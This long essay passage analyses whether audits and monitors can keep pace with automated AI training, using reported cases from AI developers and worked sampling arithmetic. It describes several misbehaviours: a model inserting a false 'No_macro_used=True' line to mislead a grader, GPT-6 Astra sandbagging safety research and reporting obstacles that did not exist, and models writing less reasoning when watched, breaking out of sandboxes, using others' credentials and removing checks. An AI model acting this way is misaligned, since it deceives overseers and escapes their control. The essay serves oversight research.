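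Kaplan tested only two small models, and their drift came from supervised fine-tuning on data known to be bad. The copy trained on correct advice made it possible to separate the effect of the harmful answers from that of training in general. A self-training run has no obvious equivalent of that copy, because the developer may not know which part of the data or reward is at fault. If they suspect a particular loophole, they can close it, run the same training again, and compare the two final models, as Wong and colleagues did. This requires a second run and checks only for the effects of the suspected loophole.

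## What developers have found in their own training runs

Most of the evidence so far comes from small models or from traits that researchers planted. OpenAI and Anthropic have also described unintended habits that their own commercial models acquired in training. Nobody knew in advance what these habits were, so these cases better indicate whether a developer would notice an unexpected change. But the companies chose which cases to publish, so the examples can't show how often training goes wrong.

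### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out the update on Friday and watched user feedback and other signals over the weekend. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The bad update was therefore in use for about five days.

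The tests before release had looked good. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test (a comparison of two versions with real users) seemed to like it, perhaps because it flattered them. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the test results instead.

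OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately, combined to cause the sycophancy. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings and similar signals give them 0.5 and 0.9. Two planned changes each move a quarter of the total weight from the main reward to those signals. With either change alone, the honest answer scores 0.725 and the flattering one 0.600. With both, the honest answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.70, so training now favours flattery, which testing each change separately would not have revealed.

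OpenAI has since started testing for sycophancy before launch and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B test results look good. The new test should catch a repeat of this mistake, but it would not have caught the next one.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the habit did not show up as a falling test score or an unusual training curve. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its writing for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem especially alarming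 at the time, and the habit continued.

The increase was much larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the mentions of goblins were coming from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The Nerdy system prompt, which asked for playful language, partly explained the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. To find out whether training had also encouraged it, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare the rewards given during reinforcement learning to outputs that mentioned the creatures and to outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured outputs that mentioned them.

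This resembles the comparison suggested earlier for models that train on their own output. It takes little compute and doesn't require access to activations. But someone first had to think of checking for goblins, and a distinctive word is much easier to measure than a slight change in attitude.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also appeared without it. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from responses with the prompt to responses without it. That is plausible, although some other influence on both could have produced the same pattern.

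OpenAI also found that the habit could pass from one stage of training to the next, because it had reused text written by its models as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Many of the examples for GPT-5.5 contained goblins or gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A model trained on these examples would mention goblins more often, and some of its output could then become training data.

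OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, about four months after the first word count. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model used the words more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt that suppresses the habit but doesn't remove it from the model.

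### Replies in the wrong language

Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The cause wasn't clear from the replies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated it using a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions.

The researchers examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model started writing in it, and they almost never mentioned any other foreign language. The word "vodka" in one prompt doesn't seem to explain the model's reply in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the model had reached that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne".

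The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. From this, the researchers guessed that someone had translated foreign prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language, which would teach a model to look for signs of the user's "real" language. They later found examples like this in the fine-tuning data.

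Retraining the model without those examples would test the cause more directly. Still, the guess was specific enough that it could easily have been wrong, so finding the examples is good evidence. The case also fits the earlier finding that an archive of training data is most useful to an auditor who knows what to look for.

The audit before Opus 4.6's release found another fault that was harder to interpret. In one test, the model had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer, although it had been instructed to report results accurately.

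The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. A different method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an answer, supported this account. Some descriptions also mentioned deception, but only where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. Searching the descriptions only for the word "deception" could have led to a more alarming conclusion.

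### Cheating without saying so

In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, which are short commands that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The model didn't explain why in anything it wrote, but descriptions of its activations referred to the line as a way to mislead a grader.

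A careful reader of the code could have noticed that the line was false. The descriptions added a likely motive, which matters because a model trying to fool its grader may do the same on other tasks, while a careless mistake might not recur. But such descriptions often contain false details, and a motive is hard to verify.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a similar case on Opus 4.6. They asked it for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in text descriptions of the model's activations. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, turned the edited text back into activations, and steered the model with the change the edit produced. It chose odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector.

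That result suggests that the descriptions can capture information about rewards that affects what a model does. It supports the account of Mythos Preview only indirectly, because the test used another model and an artificial prompt, and small changes to that prompt could change the result.

### Problems with no known cause

Anthropic had less success in tracing a more serious problem. After Claude models carried out cyberattacks on real systems, Anthropic examined their behaviour in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It found biased reasoning in the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 and searched the model's training for the source, but could not identify a single root cause. Such reasoning had become less common across its production models over time. Anthropic thinks newer training environments caused the improvement, and gives some evidence for this. Its audits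 before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

OpenAI's monitors missed a different problem in GPT-6 Astra, as thezvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI researchers using Astra for safety and alignment work noticed that it added unnecessary steps and abandoned solutions that worked. It also reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created itself. In most of these sessions, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do poor work.

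OpenAI then built a coding test that presented otherwise matched tasks as either safety research or research to make models more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety versions and about 16% on the others. Telling it to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which would mean roughly 9 percentage points instead of 6. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, didn't have this problem.

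Matching the tasks makes it unlikely that Astra did worse on the safety work simply because it was harder, but it doesn't explain the gap. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi quotes, says there is no evidence of a deliberate strategy. He suggests that Astra may find the tasks suspicious but not want to refuse them openly. Even if he is right, a developer who used such a model to build or run training monitors could get poor monitors without knowing it.

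### Less reasoning in writing

According to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. As of 3 December 2026, the team gives more attention to work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Its priorities include monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

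One reason is that investigations like those above often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also wants to catch misbehaviour during training and predict how training will affect a model. Another reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less useful as evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This ability doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 hides harmful plans, but if a model can work something out without writing it down, a monitor that reads only the text may have nothing to detect.

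OpenAI found a related change in GPT-6 Astra when it used more than 13,000 tasks to test whether the model could alter its chain of thought when asked to. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra managed this in 60.9% of cases, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. A model with this much control could leave out the passages that a monitor needs.

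In one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning made it write less, even without an instruction to do so, as Infobae reports in *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning and only called tools.

According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI says it didn't intend Astra to write out its reasoning less often and disputes a press report that blamed a new training technique. If OpenAI is right, a model's reasoning can become less informative even when nobody tries to change it.

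The decline makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. This could mean that Astra behaves better, or that the monitors miss more of its misbehaviour. Suppose each model misbehaves in 540 tasks. A monitor that detects 80% of these cases raises 432 flags, and one that detects 40% raises 216, so the count halves even though the behaviour is the same. OpenAI could check for missed cases by having people read a random sample of the unflagged tasks.

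Written reasoning is still of some use to monitors. Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that Astra can't yet consistently disguise its methods on complicated problems. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra completed a simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra often recognised the limits of the task in its reasoning before it exceeded them, so a monitor could have seen that it understood those limits.

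But the trend appears to be continuing. GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to the system card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Models that suspect a test

Good results on behavioural tests can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic ran models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. The models could solve most of the tasks only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model except Fable 5.2, which shares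 its underlying model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

A model may also suspect it is being tested without saying so. To look for this in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript, generated a description for each token, and had a grader check the descriptions for signs that the model thought it was in a test. A transcript was flagged if at least one description showed such signs.

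This rule could easily produce false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, and its errors were independent, the rule would flag about 39% of ordinary transcripts. In practice, it flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts of internal coding work, and both were conversations about designing tests. The method flagged transcripts of tests more often than transcripts of real use, and making the tests more realistic reduced the rate. These results suggest that the method measures suspicion to some extent, though nobody can check what the model believed.

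OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so developers can't assume that a model that suspects it is being tested will misbehave more in real use than in the test. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, which kept the tests useful for comparing models.

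### Monitoring and pausing a training run

OpenAI counts misalignment flags at successive training steps during reinforcement learning. It uses the counts to investigate how training contributes to bad behaviour and to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. Shao and colleagues used similar repeated measurements to detect the gradual loss of safety in their coding models. The usefulness of OpenAI's counts depends on its monitors, which it acknowledges may miss misbehaviour.

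OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for problems that its fixed tests don't cover. The agents change a task, observe how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into fixed tests for later models.

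OpenAI has also changed what its models can reach during training, and says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its most advanced models should be trained without live internet access. It runs them on isolated machines and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. It also requires safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to proceed, and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI now measures monitorability during training as well as before release, so it could in principle find out when a model's reasoning starts becoming less informative.

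Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview covers checks on training environments and data, and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard) of the company's monitoring for reinforcement learning. Three days after publishing the report, Anthropic revised it to clarify that the red-teaming had covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their work. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was pausing some model development, partly to make sure it could monitor its models. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic says it has delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, as Mathur (2026) reports in *AI’s familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn’t for everyone*. It also has a 14-day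 experimental period before using a new model for research on making models more capable. Mathur advises readers to treat both companies' claims with caution.

A pause gives people time to investigate, which they lacked in the goblin case because the next model was already in training. A fourteen-day pause would probably have been too short for the goblin problem, but plenty for the sycophancy problem, which took a weekend to recognise once the public was using the model.

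### Missing cases and outside checks

The published cases probably overrepresent habits that are easy to see. Users complained about GPT-5.1's manner, and researchers noticed Astra's poor safety work although the monitors had not flagged it. The wrong-language replies were obvious to anyone who read them. Developers are less likely to notice, and therefore to publish, a habit that rarely affects the output or appears only in unusual situations.

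Companies also have reasons to leave out cases they do know about. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi welcomes how much Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, including some alarming findings, but only on the assumption that it didn't omit the worst ones. Many of the companies' disclosures are embarrassing, which makes them more credible. OpenAI, for example, gained little by admitting that it had overruled its own testers.

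Outside reviewers can help if they see more than the company's own report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work at the evaluation organisation METR, saw only the internal version of that report. They could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its claims, but they couldn't search the training records for problems Anthropic had missed. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say its feedback didn't change their conclusions. They expect later reviews to have different terms.

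With fuller access, two teams could estimate how many unintended habits both had missed. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Suppose two teams audit the same model separately. One finds 12 unintended habits and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's 12, so its 10 are probably about half of all such habits, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving about 4. The estimate would be too low if some habits were hard for both teams to find, which is likely if both relied on the same tools.

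## Whether monitoring can keep pace with automated training

An automated training process may produce a new version of a model before auditors have finished checking the last one. Whether they can keep up depends on how often the model changes, how long an audit takes and what it costs, how rare a behaviour it can detect, and whether the tools still work on the changed model. Simple arithmetic shows how these factors interact. The numbers are illustrative unless attributed to a named study or company.

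### How many samples a rare behaviour needs

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its answers. The chance that n independent answers include no misbehaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, an auditor has to bring this down to 0.05, so

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

An auditor needs about 30,000 answers to find a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000, and 1.2 million to check 40 checkpoints this thoroughly.

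This sampling is affordable when answers are short. If each answer is 1,000 tokens long and a million tokens cost $10, the auditor pays $300 per checkpoint and $12,000 in total, about as much as the whole Athanor run cost. Long tasks are much more expensive to sample. If each attempt takes an agent four hours, 30,000 attempts take 120,000 hours for a single checkpoint.

Rare behaviour is still worth looking for, because companies run models at large scale. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its own agents in August 2026. A behaviour that occurs in one in 10,000 decisions would have occurred more than 100,000 times.

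The auditor also has to recognise the behaviour. On average, 30,000 answers would contain three bad ones. Wong and colleagues' main judge wrongly flagged 3.5% of honest attempts. A judge with the same accuracy would find two of the three bad answers and raise about 1,050 false alarms. People could not read that many transcripts for every checkpoint, so they would need a second, more accurate filter.

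If a behaviour persists once the model has acquired it, the auditor can spread the sampling over several checkpoints. With 3,000 answers per checkpoint, the chance of seeing the behaviour is 26% at each one and 95% over ten. This takes 90% fewer answers than reaching 95% at every checkpoint, but the auditor may find the behaviour ten checkpoints late. In self-training, the model may by then have written data that passes the behaviour on, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

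The formula also assumes that the test questions resemble the situations in which the model misbehaves. The AuditBench model that flattered only Anthropic researchers would have looked normal in conversations with other people, no matter how many were tested.

### Small changes and false alarms

Suppose a developer tests a model after every update and stops the run if a safety score has fallen by more than 2 points since the previous version. If each of 40 updates lowers the score by 0.5 points, every update passes, even though the score falls by 20 points in total. Comparing each version with the original model instead would stop the run at the fifth update, when the total fall reaches 2.5 points.

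The total is this large only because every change goes in the same direction. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the score by 0.5 points, the final score would typically be about 3 points from the original. Comparing the model with a fixed reference therefore helps separate steady drift from random movement, which comparing it with the previous version can't do.

A fixed reference also reduces noise problems. Kaplan's most precise tests could reliably detect changes of about 3 points or more. Detecting a change of 0.5 points between neighbouring versions would take roughly 40 times as many questions. If each version were compared with the original model instead, the same test could detect the accumulated change after six or seven updates. The developer would have to keep the same questions and judge, since a new judge could shift the scores by itself.

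More frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, 40 independent tests have an 87% chance of giving at least one. A developer who tracks 16 behaviours at 40 checkpoints runs 640 tests and should expect 32 false alarms even if nothing has changed.

The developer could require stronger evidence for an alarm by dividing the 5% error rate by 640, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole run at or below 5%. This raises the multiplier in Kaplan's formula for the minimum detectable drift from 2.8 to about 4.8 standard errors, so detecting the same change takes about three times as many questions. Alternatively, the developer could repeat each test that raises an alarm, using new questions. Only one or two false alarms would remain on average, but if each test catches 80% of real changes, requiring both to raise an alarm catches only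 64%.

Monitoring looks practical when the tests are made of short questions. It becomes harder when a person has to investigate each alarm, or when a test consists of long agent tasks.

### How fast AI development is changing

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The company examined Slack messages and other work records, and rated the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 4 it can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude worked at level 4 on 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. Around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on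 the company's most-used internal platform at any one time.

OpenAI says it has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

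These figures measure how much work agents do, not how fast models improve. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than one might infer from the figures, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Claude hasn't reached level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

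Researchers' own estimates of the speed-up are not much more reliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, questions Anthropic's use of a staff survey because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. The reviewers also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research speeds up substantially before AI can do all of it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where experts were already divided. Some expected full automation and rapid acceleration, while others saw AI as one more software tool.

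For monitoring, the number of training runs may matter more than the rate of progress. OpenAI researchers who ran experiments averaged more of them in August 2026 than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. Many experiments fail or test something minor, but any that changes a model's weights creates another version that could have learned an unwanted behavior.

### How long an audit takes

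The sandbagging game gives a rough idea of how much human work an audit can involve. In their first attempt, the auditors spent 32 person-hours per model.

If other parts of development speed up and audits don't, audits take up more of the schedule. Suppose a developer takes ten days to train a new version and four to audit it. If automation cuts training to one day, the full cycle falls from 14 days to 5, and the audit's share rises from 29% to 80%. Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into it with code, because Claude writes so much that human review has become the constraint.

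The developer in the example could start training the next version before the audit ends. A new version would then appear every day, and four audits would have to run at once. More staff or computing power could make that possible, but each result would describe a version already four days old.

Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents shows how a company can handle much larger volumes. An online monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. In August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

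This system clearly keeps up with the number of agents. It is less clear how much it misses, because people see only one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, and other AI systems choose which one. Anthropic could estimate the misses by checking a random sample of unflagged transcripts, as OpenAI could with Astra. By the same formula as before, if all 300 transcripts in a sample were clean, Anthropic could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged transcripts contained a problem, though with so many agents, that could still be a large number of transcripts.

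The system also monitors agents' actions as they work. A newly trained model may have learned a behavior that doesn't appear in its first few thousand tasks, so monitoring its actions can't replace an audit of the model itself.

### Models that keep learning while in use

All these calculations assume that the developer has a finished version to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes CodeBot, an imaginary programming assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. If CodeBot updated every hour, it would have changed 96 times by the end of a four-day audit.

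In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue that evaluators should assess how such systems change over time instead of treating them as frozen. Most deployed systems still have fixed weights, but Shao and colleagues found that memory can already change their behaviour.

Developers now usually apply safety training near the end, so little later training can undo it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this a last-mover advantage and argues that continual learning removes it, since every later update could weaken what the safety training taught. The paper also describes how goals could change without any decision by the developer. An agent might reflect on its objectives and revise them, or pick up values from other copies of the model through a shared memory.

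A developer could limit the damage by collecting the updates and releasing them in batches. If it released one batch a week, each after a four-day audit, users would only get versions that had passed their tests. But the model would learn more slowly, and a competitor that skipped this step would have a product that adapted faster.

### The expert forecast in *Loss of Oversight*

UK AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) assesses in detail whether today's methods will last. Taylor and four colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities, and combined the interviews with a literature review and their own analysis. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse.

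They rated each problem for likelihood and severity. Likelihood is the chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI can do all AI research and development. The ratings use a scale from British intelligence assessment, on which "likely" means 55–75%. Severity has four levels, from low to extremely high, and refers to the damage to one source of evidence, such as written reasoning. An extremely severe problem would substantially compromise that source and leave no clear fallback.

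The ratings are judgements, with no record of past cases to check them against. Taylor and colleagues are more confident about the overall direction than about any single problem. That can be reasonable, because if twenty independent problems each had a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 88%. But many of the problems have the same causes, such as growing capabilities, so they are more likely to occur together or not at all. One problem also wouldn't disable every kind of monitoring.

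Their forecast is compatible with a fairly positive view of oversight today. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says that existing techniques largely work well on current systems. Taylor, speaking for himself, writes that overseers can usually catch models that deliberately do something bad, and can usually find a hidden goal if the model is aware of it. Problems that a model isn't aware of are much harder to find. The loss of refusals in Shao and colleagues' coding models may well be one of these problems, since nothing suggests the models knew they had changed.

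The techniques work because current models happen to reason and store memories in readable text, have a limited ability to game tests, and use internal concepts that people can interpret. Developers don't routinely measure many of these properties, and UK AISI warns that some oversight could therefore disappear unnoticed.

### Where the experts disagree

The experts disagreed about whether companies will switch to models that reason entirely in their internal states. Such a model could work through a problem without writing anything down, so monitors that read a model's reasoning would have nothing to check. They also disagreed about how far models will come to use concepts that people don't have. This matters for long training runs because a probe needs labelled examples, and people can't label examples of a concept they don't understand.

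They also disagreed about whether developers could prevent harm without reading a model's reasoning, by watching its actions and blocking or reversing suspicious ones. If so, developers can tolerate some uncertainty about what training taught the model. This approach seems least adequate when the model's job is to train another model, since the harm may not appear until someone uses the new model.

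Another dispute is whether honeypots, staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave, provide meaningful evidence. Researchers could instead train models to be honest about their own behaviour, but the experts disagreed about whether that honesty would carry over from training to real use.

The case for pessimism about written reasoning has grown stronger since the interviews. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says the company is becoming less able to rely on written reasoning, and the Astra measurements described earlier support this. He gives three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and because developers have to supervise those messages, it is harder to keep the reasoning free from training pressure. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve more problems without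 writing it out.

White-box methods are the obvious substitute, but Taylor and colleagues don't think they are mature enough yet. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has shifted some of its effort from fully reverse-engineering models to simpler methods that it can test on practical safety problems. Probes that are quick to build and refit suit a model that keeps changing, but they are less suited to finding a trait that nobody has thought of, which is where a fuller understanding of the model would help most.

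Pachocki still thinks the problems with written reasoning may be solvable. He suggests training monitors that also have direct access to a model's internals. Taylor and colleagues recommend keeping the most informative sources of evidence out of training so they can serve as an independent check. They also want developers to forecast how long the properties their safety arguments rely on will last.

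### Automating the auditors

The best reason to think monitoring can keep up is that AI can speed up auditing as well as training. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets, and lists several ways automation could narrow it. Agents that take over routine coding leave people more time for oversight. They produce logs, written reasoning and activations, so their work can be easier to audit than a person's. A company can watch agents continuously, which employees would not accept. Better AI systems may make fewer mistakes and so need less checking.

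Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, sets out a plan for an automated auditor at the research organisation Transluce. The auditor would first learn from a large collection of experiments on one "subject" model, then practise on oversight tasks with checkable answers, and finally learn to answer questions asked in ordinary language.

The auditor would turn each question into a short program. A program that tests for sandbagging, for example, has one model write 20 tasks. The subject model does each task twice, once labeled as a safety evaluation and once unlabeled, and another model rates the answers from 0 to 10. If the average rating is 7.4 without the label and 5.6 with it, the gap is 1.8, which is above the threshold of 1.5 in Steinhardt's example.

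After training on many such programs and their results, the auditor should also be able to work backwards from a result, such as a gap above 1.5, to the kinds of task likely to produce it. A person could then run the program on those tasks to check the prediction. This is an advantage over an auditor that only gives an opinion, and it could greatly reduce the sampling needed, because the tests would concentrate on situations where problems are likely.

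Steinhardt argues that the training data can never be wrong, since running a program gives its true result. That holds for the program's output, but the program may not measure what the auditor wanted to know. For example, if a model recognises tests without being told, it will do equally badly with and without the label, so the gap between the two will be zero. An auditor that learned from experiments on one checkpoint would also need new experiments as training changed the subject model, though perhaps far fewer than at the start. Steinhardt's plan, published in July 2026, is a vision for future work and not yet evidence that such an auditor would succeed.

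Existing automated auditors are fast, but even the best-equipped ones in AuditBench often missed the planted behaviour. The simplest forms of model diffing also need little computing time. A developer could run Diff Mining at every checkpoint, though an auditor would still have to interpret the tokens it lists.

### When auditors and models fail together

A second auditor helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each misses 30% of problems. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 9%, but if they miss the same problems, that figure stays at 30%. The judges that Wong and colleagues compared showed signs of shared weaknesses, as did the Athanor agents, which chose the same dataset. Taylor lists research on which monitoring methods tend to fail together among the work he would most like to see.

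An auditor from the same family as the model being trained is more likely to miss problems, because neither model would detect a bias that both inherited from their training data.

EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* describes oversight as a race in which early success makes later success easier. Developers depend on AI to help them monitor more capable AI, and that help is good only as long as they can catch and correct models that don't cooperate. A developer who falls behind may lose the tools needed to catch up. GPT-6 Astra's weak safety research is an example of how this could begin, even without intent by the model.

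The resources developers devote to auditing also matter. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI R&D computing power for safety work, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Within AI-driven R&D, safety work's share of computing power was about 12%. Anthropic warns that computing power is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of time but little computing power. Still, frequent audits with many samples would need computing power, and the higher share for AI-driven work suggests that safety research can use automation too.

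### Slower progress and deliberate pauses

Monitoring would be easier if automated research accelerated progress less than some people fear. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, argues that runaway self-improvement requires a closed loop in which each model makes bigger improvements than the last, without the process losing efficiency. He expects friction to break all of these assumptions, making progress closer to linear than exponential. Adding agents and computing power brings more repetition and waste, and agents are good at improving one measure but much worse at balancing many. In his view, over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things.

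Since Lambert wrote this in March 2026, the Athanor agents have matched a developer's own version of a small model on several abilities at once. This weakens his point about narrow optimisation, although improving a leading model is much harder. His argument is also about how fast models improve, not how many versions are produced. A wasteful process with thousands of agents might produce a very large number of checkpoints but only modest progress.

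Pachocki believes the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. But he also expects progress to "increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". If developers hold training back until they have that confidence, monitoring will keep pace.

Pachocki says no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He thinks the best argument for moving quickly is that defenders will need powerful models to protect computer systems and other infrastructure from dangerous AI. His call for caution is somewhat more credible because slowing down would cost his own company money, although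 shared standards would also hold back its competitors.

Outside auditors would need more access than they have usually had. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to that of its employees. They could then observe a training run while it can still be changed.

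Slowing work on one class of models may not reduce the total amount of training to monitor, as OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows. After early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the company moved work on it to more secure environments, and the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% within a week. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2% over the same week, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that total chip use in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%. The restrictions gave OpenAI more time to examine its most capable model, but its monitors still had about as much training to watch as before.
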